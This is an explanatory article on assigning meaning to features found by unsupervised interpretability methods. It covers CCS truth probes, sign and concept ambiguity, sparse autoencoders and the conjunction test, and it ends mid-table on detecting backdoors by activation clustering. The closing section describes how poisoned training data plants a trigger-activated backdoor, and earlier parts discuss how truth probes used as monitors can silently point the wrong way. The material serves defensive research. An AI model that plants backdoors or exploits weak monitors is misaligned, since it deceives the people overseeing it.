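# Assigning meaning to features found by unsupervised interpretability methods

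## What unsupervised methods find and what they leave undecided

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks, especially large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Much of it is supervised, meaning that a researcher collects examples of some property, labels them by hand and looks for a trace of the property in the network's internal numbers. Unsupervised methods use no labels. They find structure, such as a line along which sentences spread out or a division of inputs into groups. Someone then has to decide what the structure stands for, and can be wrong even when the structure is real.

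### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into small pieces, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector, often with thousands of numbers. This vector is the *activation*, written h(x) below for an input x. To classify a whole sentence, researchers usually read the activation at the last token, because that position can draw on all the text before it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses the last token for this reason.

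A *direction* is a line through the space of possible activations. Given a vector v along the line, each input gets a score,

s(x) = v · h(x),

and the scores rank the inputs. The vector −v lies on the same line and ranks them the other way round.

A *linear probe* is a small classifier built on such a score. It computes p(x) = σ(θ · h(x) + b), where θ is a direction, b shifts the cutoff, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe reads the network's activations without changing how the network runs. In the supervised case, labeled examples determine θ and b. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a probe for truth, which takes activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, as input. After some preprocessing, it correctly classified 94% of the statements in a test set of unambiguous lies and truths.

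### Why anyone works without labels

Labeled probes work well, but in the interesting cases people have no good labels to give. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and that a model trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. The hope is that the model still represents the right answer somewhere, and that a method that doesn't rely on human judgment could extract it.

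There is some evidence for this hope. Across ten question-answering datasets and five models, the unsupervised probe of Burns and colleagues averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a supervised probe. They also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe on its activations stayed above 80%. The models behaved much the same when the preceding answers were correct, which weakens this evidence, because the prefix may have lowered accuracy by being unusual rather than by being false.

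### Contrast pairs

Finding a direction for truth without labels requires inputs that differ in truth and little else. A *contrast pair* is two versions of a text, one true and one false, that differ only in the answer or in one content word. Burns and colleagues append "Yes" to one copy of a yes-no question and "No" to the other. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, swaps a word instead, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". He avoids inserting "not" because negation moves the activation along its own direction. A sentence's *statement polarity* is whether it is affirmative or negated, which is separate from whether it is true.

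Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other cancels most of what the two sentences share. With Yes/No pairs, the final word would still dominate the difference, so Burns and colleagues first subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. Principal component analysis (PCA) or a similar method can then find the direction along which the differences vary most. Burns and colleagues' main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), instead trains a probe to give the two versions confident and opposite answers.

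Vicidomini points out that human knowledge can enter the dataset even if the algorithm never sees a label. Writing the pair "star" and "planet" takes someone who knows which answer is correct. Yes/No pairs don't require this knowledge, since anyone can append both answers to a question, even one that nobody can answer.

### Sign: which end is which

Vicidomini also proves that changing the labels does not change the line his method finds. Let pair i have activations hᵢᴬ and hᵢᴮ, and let sᵢ be +1 or −1 depending on which version is labeled true. The signed difference is dᵢ = sᵢ(hᵢᴬ − hᵢᴮ). The principal direction depends only on the sum of the products dᵢdᵢᵀ. Each product contains sᵢ only as sᵢ², which equals 1, so the labels have no effect on the sum.

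It follows that the line cannot contain the information about which end is "true". This is *sign ambiguity*, and it amounts to one missing bit. Take three contrast pairs, with invented scores:

| Statement | Score | Reversed score | True? | Sounds familiar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 2.0 | −2.0 | yes | yes |
| Cats are mammals | 1.1 | −1.1 | yes | yes |
| The Sun is a planet | 0.3 | −0.3 | no | no |
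| The Sun is a star | −0.2 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| Cats are reptiles | −1.3 | 1.3 | no | no |
| Paris is the capital of Peru | −2.4 | 2.4 | no | no |

A reader needs to know the facts to see that high scores mean "true", with one error in the middle. The numbers alone are equally consistent with the reversed column, which would rate "Paris is the capital of Peru" as very likely to be true.

The usual measure of how well a score separates two classes is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler meaning than its name: the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting one half. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of such a pair,

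A = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻).

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance. The table gives nine pairs of a true and a false statement, and the true one scores higher in all but the Sun pair, so A = 8/9, or about 0.89. Reversing the score reverses the order within every pair and leaves ties unchanged, so A becomes 1 − A. The reversed column therefore has an AUROC of 1/9, or about 0.11.

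An AUROC near 0 therefore means that the direction separates the classes very well but has the wrong sign. Vicidomini fitted a direction on affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and it scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Reversing the direction would have raised the score on negated statements to 0.921 but lowered the score on affirmative ones to 0.019, so neither sign was right for both.

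Published results can hide the problem. Burns and colleagues computed accuracy on each test set under both possible orientations and kept the higher figure. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) likewise chose the orientation with the larger AUROC for their fully unsupervised probes. This is a fair way to test whether the information is present, but it uses the test labels to choose the orientation, which the unsupervised method leaves undecided. It also means that the score, max(A, 1 − A), can never fall below 0.5. Someone using the probe on questions without known answers would have no labels for making this choice.

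### Permutation: which group is which

*Clustering* sorts activations into groups instead of ranking them along a line. In its simplest form, each of K groups has a center mₖ, and each input goes to the nearest one:

c(x) = the k that minimizes ‖h(x) − mₖ‖.

The algorithm alternates between assigning inputs to clusters and moving the cluster centers until nothing changes. Burns and colleagues tried two ways of clustering the differences within contrast pairs. These reached 70.1% and 70.2% accuracy, both within about a point of CCS.

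The output is a set of arbitrarily numbered groups. If we cut the six statements at zero, the first three rows may come out as group 1 and the rest as group 2, and another run may number them the other way. This is called *permutation ambiguity*. K groups can be matched to K class names in K! ways, which is 2 for two groups, 6 for three and 3,628,800 for ten. Statisticians have long known the same problem in mixture models, which describe data as a blend of several distributions. *Clustering Multivariate Data using Factor Analytic Bayesian Mixtures* (2019) notes that the likelihood, the measure of how well the model fits, has K! symmetric regions, one for each numbering. More data does not help, because every numbering fits equally well. With two groups cut from one line, permutation ambiguity and sign ambiguity are the same problem, and one bit of information resolves both. With three or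 more groups they differ, because there are more than two possible numberings and reversing the order gives only one of the alternatives.

Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, objects to calling the arbitrary numbering of groups a defect of the model, because the numbers are only an artifact of writing the groups down in some order. He is surely right about the mathematics, but this doesn't help someone who needs to know which group contains the lies. He also warns, more importantly here, that people may read real subgroups into a mixture that fits well when its components are only a convenient way to describe a lumpy distribution. Two clusters of activations may not correspond to any two classes that people have words for.

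### Concept: what the line is about

Now read the last column of the table. In each pair the true sentence is also the one people write more often, so "sounds familiar" fits the scores exactly as well as "true" does. The AUROC is 0.89 under either name. This is *concept ambiguity*: several properties fit the same feature on the data at hand. (A *feature* here is any unit a method returns, whether a direction, a cluster or one entry in a learned dictionary.)

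A researcher who correctly orients the line as "high means true" may still have a familiarity detector. Only inputs on which the two readings disagree can separate them, such as "Humans use only ten percent of their brains", which is familiar but false, or "Hafnium has atomic number 72", which is true but rarely stated. Familiarity and truth do differ in practice. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates familiarity from the probability a model gives to a statement's key word, and true and false statements generally both ranked above fictional and made-up ones in familiarity.

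This ambiguity caused errors when Canavan and colleagues tested methods on LIAR, a collection of political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, every method they tested except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that agreed better with political leaning. They think the methods find whichever property is most salient to the model, regardless of which one the researcher had in mind. They could detect the mismatch only because LIAR has both sets of labels.

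The competing property can also be trivial. Vicidomini ends every sentence with a period so that both versions in a pair have the same last token. When he removed the period, the AUROC at the embedding layer, where the network has not yet computed anything, averaged 0.534 across six models instead of 0.500. This small signal can only come from the words themselves. Even a truth probe that works well may measure something close to truth instead of truth itself. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concede in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that their probes probably capture an overlap of fact and widely accepted belief.

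I think concept ambiguity is the hardest of these problems. There are two possible signs and K! ways to name K clusters, so a researcher can list those candidates and eliminate them, but nobody has a list of all the properties that might happen to correlate with truth on a particular dataset.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active units out of a large dictionary. It has two steps. The encoder computes a strength for each feature i,

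fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · h(x) + bᵢ),

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The decoder then adds up the feature directions dᵢ, each weighted by its strength:

ĥ(x) = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training rewards a close match between ĥ and h and penalizes large total activity, which pushes most strengths to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

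In classical dictionary learning, the older family to which SAEs belong, the order and sign of the features are arbitrary, as *Dictionary Identification* (2009) explains. The sign is arbitrary because (−zᵢ)(−dᵢ) = zᵢdᵢ, so flipping both a direction and its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The ReLU in an SAE removes this ambiguity by preventing negative coefficients. The order remains arbitrary, but this is mostly harmless. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found at number 31,164,353 could just as well have been number 12.

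The drawback is that a concept with two ends needs two features. Applying a ReLU to the scores in the table leaves only the first three statements above zero, so "Cats are reptiles" and "Paris is the capital of Peru" get the same score of zero as "The Sun is a star". A second feature pointing the other way has to cover the low end. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) treats this splitting as a flaw and proposes an SAE that keeps the strongest coefficients, whether positive or negative. One of its features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a similar approach. These designs avoid the split, but they bring back the question of which end is which.

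Unsupervised methods don't determine what a feature represents, whether or not they use a ReLU. A feature that fires on passages about lying might represent the topic of lying, fiction with liars in it, or the model's own dishonesty. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature's description as a hypothesis about its behavior, and they consider selected activating examples alone to be weak evidence for a label.

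### The order of the work

The first step in interpreting an unnamed direction is to orient it by choosing its sign, since the wrong sign reverses every later result. Logical relations between statements may settle the sign without labels. The next step is to anchor the direction, which means tying it to a meaning with outside information, typically a few examples whose answers are undisputed. Interpretation of clusters also starts at this step, with K! ways to assign K names to K clusters instead of two orientations. A ReLU feature has no sign ambiguity, so its interpretation starts with a proposed label, now often written by a language model (auto-interpretation).

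Once a feature has a proposed name, the remaining work is the same for all of these methods. The researcher tests the name on other inputs, chosen so that rival interpretations, such as familiarity, predict something different. The researcher then adds the direction to the activations (steering) or removes the feature's contribution (ablation) to see whether the model's output changes as the name predicts. This intervention is needed because a probe can read a property that the network never uses, and reading activations alone can't reveal this.

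The last stage is monitoring, when the probe runs on new cases and someone acts on its alarms. Canavan and colleagues give the example of catching AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. No suitable labeled cases exist for this task, so a bad method can keep failing unnoticed until the failure is catastrophic.

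## Choosing which end of a truth direction means "true" without labels

A truth direction with the wrong sign turns every right answer into a wrong one. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a good method for studying this problem because its training procedure doesn't determine the sign, and Burns and colleagues suggested a way to find it without labels, using the words "and" and "or".

### How CCS works

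CCS starts from Yes/No contrast pairs. For a question q, x⁺ is the text ending in "Yes" and x⁻ the one ending in "No".

Normalizing the two groups separately, to remove the effect of the final word, gives

h̃(x⁺) = h(x⁺) − μ⁺ and h̃(x⁻) = h(x⁻) − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation of all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ that of all the "No" texts. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which matters less.

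A linear probe, p = σ(θ · h̃ + b), then scores both texts. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for its outputs, the loss for one question is

L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The *consistency loss* is the squared difference between one and the sum of the probe's outputs for a statement and its negation. It is zero when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities should. A useless probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the *confidence loss*, the square of the smaller output, penalizes that output. The confidence loss alone would not be enough, since a probe could bring it to zero by classifying both texts as false.

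Training starts from a random θ and adjusts θ and b to lower the average loss. Burns and colleagues do this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average the two estimates that the answer is "Yes",

p̃(q) = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)],

and compare the result with 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give 0.85. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this comparison is the same as asking whether θ · (h̃(x⁺) − h̃(x⁻)) is positive. The cutoff b drops out, and the answer depends only on which way θ points. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their loss doesn't specify whether a value above 0.5 means "Yes" or "No".

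### What reversing the probe does to the loss

Replacing θ and b by −θ and −b turns every output p into 1 − p. Here is what that does to the loss for two pairs of outputs:

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

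In the upper two rows the original and the reversed probe give opposite answers at the same cost. In the lower two rows the reversed probe is cheaper. A little algebra gives the difference in general:

L(original) − L(reversed) = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)(1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|).

A probe and its reversed version have the same loss when the probe's two outputs sum to one, which the consistency loss trains them to do. If the sum is above one, the reversed probe has the lower loss. But the loss formula doesn't include the correct answer, and a sum above one only means that the probe rates both texts too high, which can happen whether the right answer is "Yes" or "No". When training runs end up with opposite signs, keeping the one with the lowest loss may therefore pick a sign for a reason unrelated to truth.

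Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, call this an unmotivated downward bias and remove it with a symmetrized loss. In the version that later work uses, the confidence loss is the square of the smallest of four numbers, p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Both of the lower rows then have a loss of 0.02, so the loss contains no information about the sign. They also prove more generally that for any yes-no property of the questions, some probe has the same loss. The reversed probe is the simplest example.

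The symmetry becomes a practical problem when someone draws a conclusion from the probe's outputs. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, apply CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements. They call a model "safe-aligned" if the probe scores agreement with the safe statement high and agreement with the harmful one low, and "harm-aligned" if the scores are the other way round. Their illustrative scores are 0.92 and 0.11 for a safe-aligned model and 0.14 and 0.91 for a harm-aligned one. Reversing the probe on the safe-aligned model gives 0.08 and 0.89, close to the harm-aligned scores.

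The two measures that Sadiekh and colleagues introduce can't show whether a probe is reversed. Polar consistency multiplies the signs of two differences, and a reversal flips both signs, so the product stays the same. A reversal also leaves the contradiction index unchanged whenever the "Yes" and "No" outputs sum to one. The measures still serve their main purpose, which is to check whether a probe treats opposite statements as opposites. But concluding that a model is harm-aligned requires separate evidence that the probe points the right way, because a reversed probe on a harmless model would produce the same numbers as a correctly oriented probe on a harm-aligned one.

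### The principal-component version

Burns and colleagues' principal-component method needs no training. It finds the unit vector w along which the differences c = h̃(x⁺) − h̃(x⁻) vary most, and classifies each question by the sign of w · c. The sign ambiguity is easier to see here, because the variance depends on w only through (w · c)², which is the same for w and −w.

This method seems to make no use of logic, but that impression is wrong, as EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, shows in its 2024 write-up of a related method called VINC-S. Let a and b be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along w. Then

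Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

The left side is large when the two scores vary a lot and move in opposite directions. Moving in opposite directions is a loose form of the consistency that CCS requires. Reversing w changes the sign of both a and b, which leaves their covariance unchanged. EleutherAI states that nothing in the method determines which side is "true", and uses labeled examples to choose the sign.

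The choice of loss also seems to matter little for accuracy. In *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, Emmons (2023) argues that the pairs account for almost all of CCS's performance, and that standard unsupervised methods do about as well when given the same pairs. So a better loss of the same kind is unlikely to show which end of the direction means "true", because the two statements in a pair are still opposites if "true" and "false" are swapped.

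Vicidomini's proof that labels drop out of the axis makes this exact, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the differences between the true and the false statement are (2, 0) in one pair and (1, 1) in another. The axis depends on the sum of the products ddᵀ, which is

[4 0; 0 0] + [1 1; 1 1] = [5 1; 1 1],

with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix. Its principal direction is about (0.97, 0.23). If someone labels the second pair the wrong way round, its difference becomes (−1, −1). The product of this vector with itself is still [1 1; 1 1], so the axis doesn't move.

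The *average* difference does change, from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5), so the lemma holds only for raw differences. Standard PCA software subtracts the average first, so applying it to true-minus-false differences would make the result depend on the labels. Burns and colleagues' version avoids this because it subtracts "No" from "Yes" without using truth labels, and the separate normalization already makes those differences average to zero.

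Vicidomini used 45 pairs of statements about common facts. There are about 35 trillion ways to label one statement in each pair as true, and the axis reduces these to two, one for each choice of which end means "true".

He distinguishes three levels at which labels can enter:

- Building the pairs takes factual knowledge when the pairs are of the "star" and "planet" kind.
- Estimating the axis requires only that the two statements in a pair differ in truth value.
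- Orienting the axis takes one bit, which he fits on training data, and scoring it takes labels for the held-out pairs.

He therefore calls his method label-free "up to sign" rather than "unsupervised". The distinction is useful because "unsupervised" often covers all three levels in this literature, although CCS with Yes/No pairs is label-free only at the first two.

His permutation test illustrates the lemma. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the oriented axis reached an AUROC of 0.938 on held-out pairs. He then reran the whole procedure 200 times, including the choice of the best layer, each time randomly swapping "true" and "false" within the pairs. The scrambled runs averaged 0.588, and none reached 0.938. Scrambling leaves the axis in place and destroys only its orientation and the labels used for scoring, so these runs should score near chance. They score slightly above it because he takes the best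 of 29 layers each time.

### CCS as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tried to explain why CCS needs two loss terms and eventually replaced both. On Amazon reviews, their Llama-2-7b probes reached 93% accuracy with both terms, 94% with only the confidence loss, and 67% with only the consistency loss.

Their explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve along a direction in which the activations barely vary, since every output then sits near 0.5 and each pair sums to about one. The confidence loss helps by pushing θ toward directions with high variance, but this also biases CCS toward whatever varies most. A researcher wants a direction along which the two activations in a pair cancel *relative to* how much activations generally vary along it.

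That goal has an exact solution. Put the normalized "Yes" activations in the rows of a matrix X⁺ and the "No" activations in the rows of X⁻, and solve

−(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺) v = ν v.

A vector v that solves this equation is an *eigenvector*, and ν is its *eigenvalue*. The eigenvector with the largest ν is the direction along which the two members of a pair are most strongly opposed. The matrix is the covariance part of EleutherAI's formula, without the two variance terms.

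The eigenproblem needs no random starting point, which can heavily affect CCS results. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starts, while the eigenproblem scored 82%. The eigenproblem also did much better than the principal-component version in some cases. When Schouten and Bloem read activations at the final period of statements about cities, the principal component scored 51% and the eigenproblem 99%.

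If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single property. If two stand out, the top direction may track something other than truth. This happened on the reasoning dataset COPA, where the top direction tracked sentiment.

None of this settles the sign, because if v solves the equation, so does −v, with the same eigenvalue. The original CCS loss differed slightly between a probe and its reverse, but that difference has disappeared, so the ambiguity is now exact. It may also be harder to notice. CCS can produce different signs from different starts, so users can notice the ambiguity, whereas an eigenvector routine typically returns the same vector every time, which makes an arbitrary sign look stable. The number of signs to choose also grows with the number of directions. Schouten and Bloem found three directions that together encode truth and polarity, and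 these can be oriented in eight ways.

### The conjunction test

To find which end means "true", a method needs a relation between statements that changes when "true" and "false" are swapped. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose using conjunction ("A and B") and disjunction ("A or B"). Negation doesn't work, because "exactly one of these two is true" means the same as "exactly one of these two is false".

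Suppose a probe has sorted statements into two clusters, and statements A and B fall in different ones. If the clusters separate true statements from false ones, then exactly one of A and B is true, so "A and B" is false and "A or B" is true. The cluster that contains "A and B" is therefore the "false" cluster, and the one that contains "A or B" is the "true" cluster.

Suppose "Cats are mammals" falls in cluster 1 and "Paris is the capital of Peru" falls in cluster 2. The researcher gives the network "Cats are mammals and Paris is the capital of Peru", which falls in cluster 2. The version with "or" falls in cluster 1. Joining a true statement and a false one with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one, so cluster 1 means "true". The researcher doesn't need to know anything about cats or Paris, and the same steps would work with two statements that nobody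 can check.

Only pairs of sentences from different clusters help identify which cluster is true. If A and B have the same truth value, "A and B" and "A or B" have that value too, so all four sentences fall in the same cluster, whether it is the true one or the false one.

Real probes make mistakes, so one pair is not enough. With the 71.2% average accuracy of CCS, and assuming balanced answers and independent errors, two statements from different clusters really have opposite truth values only 59% of the time (0.712² + 0.288²). In the other 41% of cases the two compounds have the same truth value. A sensible statistic is therefore the average of

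s(A or B) − s(A and B)

over many pairs, where s is the probe's score. Pairs with opposite truth values push the average up if high scores mean "true" and down if they mean "false", and the misjudged pairs contribute roughly nothing. Restricting the test to statements with extreme scores should reduce the number of misjudged pairs.

Burns and colleagues present the test as possible in principle but didn't use it in their evaluation. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) took up the idea and used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. The test has not become standard practice, and most of the later work discussed here uses labels to choose the sign.

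### What the test depends on

The conjunction test needs no labels for individual statements, but information from outside still has to come in somewhere. It comes in through the words "and" and "or". This table shows where the four sentences land if everything works:

| A | B | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If cluster 1 means "true", the table gives the ordinary meanings of "and" and "or". If cluster 1 means "false", the third column describes a word that makes a sentence false only when both parts are false, which is what "or" does, and the fourth column describes "and". So the table fits equally well whether cluster 1 means "true" and the words have their ordinary meanings, or cluster 1 means "false" and the words have swapped meanings. Logicians call this *duality*, and it follows from De Morgan's law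 that "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)".

The test assumes that the language model can tell "and" from "or". This is uncontroversial, and a much weaker assumption than that people can label hard questions correctly. But the test also assumes that the probe's direction responds to the truth of a compound sentence in the same way as it responds to the truth of a simple one. A model can understand "and" while a given direction in one of its layers mostly reflects the last clause. Both compounds would then get about the same score, and the test would not show which end means "true".

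A worse problem would arise if the words "and" and "or" themselves moved activations along the direction. If every sentence with "or" scored a little higher than the same sentence with "and", regardless of its truth, the statistic above would be positive whichever end meant "true". The researcher can check for this using pairs from the *same* cluster. The two compounds built from each pair should have equal truth values, so any consistent difference between their scores comes from the words, and the researcher can subtract it.

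The most direct evidence on whether probes carry over to compound sentences comes from an experiment posted online as *CCS on compound sentences*. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, and joined candidate answers to the same question with "and" or "or". These are the average accuracies of CCS probes trained on simple answers only, with random directions for comparison:

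| Test sentences | CCS, Llama 2 70B | Random, Llama 2 70B | CCS, Llama 3 70B | Random, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers | 75.9% | 60.2% | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| "A1 and A2" | 74.8% | 58.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| "A1 or A2" | 63.8% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 55.1% |

Probes carried over to "and" with almost no loss of accuracy but did much worse on "or". The post suggests that the mixture of inclusive and exclusive "or" caused the drop. If so, the conjunction test should be affected less than one would expect from these results, because the two kinds of "or" differ only when both parts are true, and the test is meant to find pairs with one true part.

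A more serious problem is that each accuracy in the table may be the better of the direction's two orientations on that set of sentences. Random directions averaged 55% to 65%, which strongly suggests this, because a random direction is equally likely to point either way and would average 50% with a fixed orientation. If so, the table shows that the line carries over from simple sentences to compound ones, but not whether its sign does. A probe whose sign reversed on every sentence with "and" would get the same 75%, and it would make the conjunction test choose the wrong end.

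Collecting more pairs wouldn't help against such a reversal. If the errors were independent and each pair gave the right sign only 61% of the time, a majority vote over 101 pairs would still be right about 99% of the time. The main risk is therefore a systematic error that all the pairs share.

Logic could also enter during training. The same post proposes, without testing it, to add a term to the CCS loss,

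L_and = [p(A and B) − p(A) p(B)]².

The proposal was meant to exclude irrelevant features, but it would also break the symmetry between a probe and its reverse. If the probe outputs 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.1 for "A and B", the penalty term is (0.1 − 0.09)², or 0.0001. Reversing the probe gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, which raises the penalty to (0.9 − 0.09)², or about 0.66. However, multiplying p(A) by p(B) is correct only if A and B are independent, which two answers to the same question usually aren't. The method also relies on knowing that "and" means "and" rather than "or", because the reversed outputs would fit the corresponding "or" term well.

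### How accuracy scores hide a wrong sign

Later evaluations often follow Burns and colleagues in reporting the accuracy of whichever orientation scores higher on each test set, a step Farquhar and colleagues call *truth-disambiguation*. Under this rule, a probe that gets every question wrong scores 100%.

This rule also raises the score of a probe that knows nothing. Suppose that it answers 100 questions by flipping a coin. If it gets 44 right, the rule counts this as 56. The average reported accuracy is about

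0.5 + 1/√(2πn),

which is 54% for n = 100. Burns and colleagues had 400 test questions for most datasets, which brings the figure down to 52%, so luck of this kind contributes little to their averages.

Random directions in real activations do much better than chance. In Fry and colleagues' comparison, they averaged 64% over four models and five datasets, against 71% for CCS and 87% for supervised probes. They reached 73% on DeBERTa and slightly outperformed CCS on GPT-Neo, by 56% to 55%. A random direction usually picks up a little of the difference between true and false statements, with either sign, and the scoring rule then corrects the sign. So the baseline for a CCS result scored this way is nearer 64% than 50%.

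The best-known result in this literature, an average accuracy of 71.2% for CCS against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers, came from an uneven comparison. A model's "Yes" already has a fixed meaning, while CCS used one bit from the test labels to choose which end of its direction meant "true". Burns and colleagues obtained the result in 2022 on models such as T5 and GPT-J, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

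The transfer experiments have a similar weakness. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on the others, and a probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% elsewhere. They took this as evidence that models may represent truth in the same way across tasks. But if the rule chooses the orientation again for each test set, a probe whose high scores mean "true" on product reviews and "false" on news topics would appear to transfer perfectly. This would be a serious failure for a user, because the sign learned on questions they can check would be wrong on the ones they can't.

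The remedy is to fix the orientation on one set of questions and keep it for the next. Farquhar and colleagues did this in an experiment where they suspected probes would give wrong answers about companies. They chose the sign using only texts on other topics, because using all the texts might have flipped it and hidden the effect. Schouten and Bloem report accuracies as low as 45%, which would be impossible under the better-of-two rule because it never gives accuracies below 50%.

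## Deciding what each cluster of activations stands for

Orienting a direction only requires choosing between two options, but when a method returns clusters, someone has to work out what each one contains, and a cluster may contain nothing in particular. Security researchers face this problem when they look for tampered training data, and have proposed several rules for naming clusters without labeled examples.

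### Activation clustering

An attacker who can add examples to a training set can plant a *backdoor*, which makes a network behave normally until an input contains a certain trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) gives the example of training images that show stop signs with a sticker on them but are labeled "speed limit". A network trained on these images recognizes ordinary stop signs but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. Ordinary tests miss this because the test images don't contain the sticker.

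Their method rests on the idea that the network calls a real speed limit sign and a stickered stop sign by the same name for different reasons, which should show in its activations. It has five steps:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run each training example through the network and record the activation at the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by class.
4. Within each class, reduce the activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a relative of PCA that looks for statistically independent directions.
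5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, the standard nearest-center algorithm.

With 10% of the data poisoned in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%, so the separation comes from what the network computes. Activation clustering reached 100% accuracy on traffic signs and on movie reviews.

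With k = 2, k-means always returns two clusters, even for a class with no poisoned examples. The defender therefore has to decide for each class whether the first cluster is poisoned, the second is, or neither is.

### Three rules for naming the clusters

*Relative size* is the simplest rule. If the defender believes an attacker can poison at most a certain share of a class, the defender labels any cluster smaller than that share as poisoned. This assumes that poisoned examples are a minority of the class and that clean classes split into clusters of fairly equal size.

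The *silhouette score* measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, let a be the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b the average distance to the members of the other cluster. The score is the average of

(b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette score is close to 1 for two tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for an arbitrary cut through a single cloud. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. This assumes that each clean class forms a single cloud. The score doesn't identify which cluster is poisoned, so they choose the smaller one, assuming that the attacker can't poison more than half of a class.

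*Exclusionary reclassification* removes a cluster, trains a new network on the rest of the data, and uses it to classify the removed examples. Let l be the number that get their original label and p the number that get the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the cluster counts as poisoned, because a network that wasn't trained on the stickered stop signs should classify them as stop signs instead of giving them their original label.

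Chen and colleagues applied all three rules to poisoned and clean versions of ten classes. Here are six of them:

| Class | Smaller cluster (poisoned / clean version) | Silhouette (poisoned / clean) | l/p (poisoned / clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.74 |
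| Speed limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

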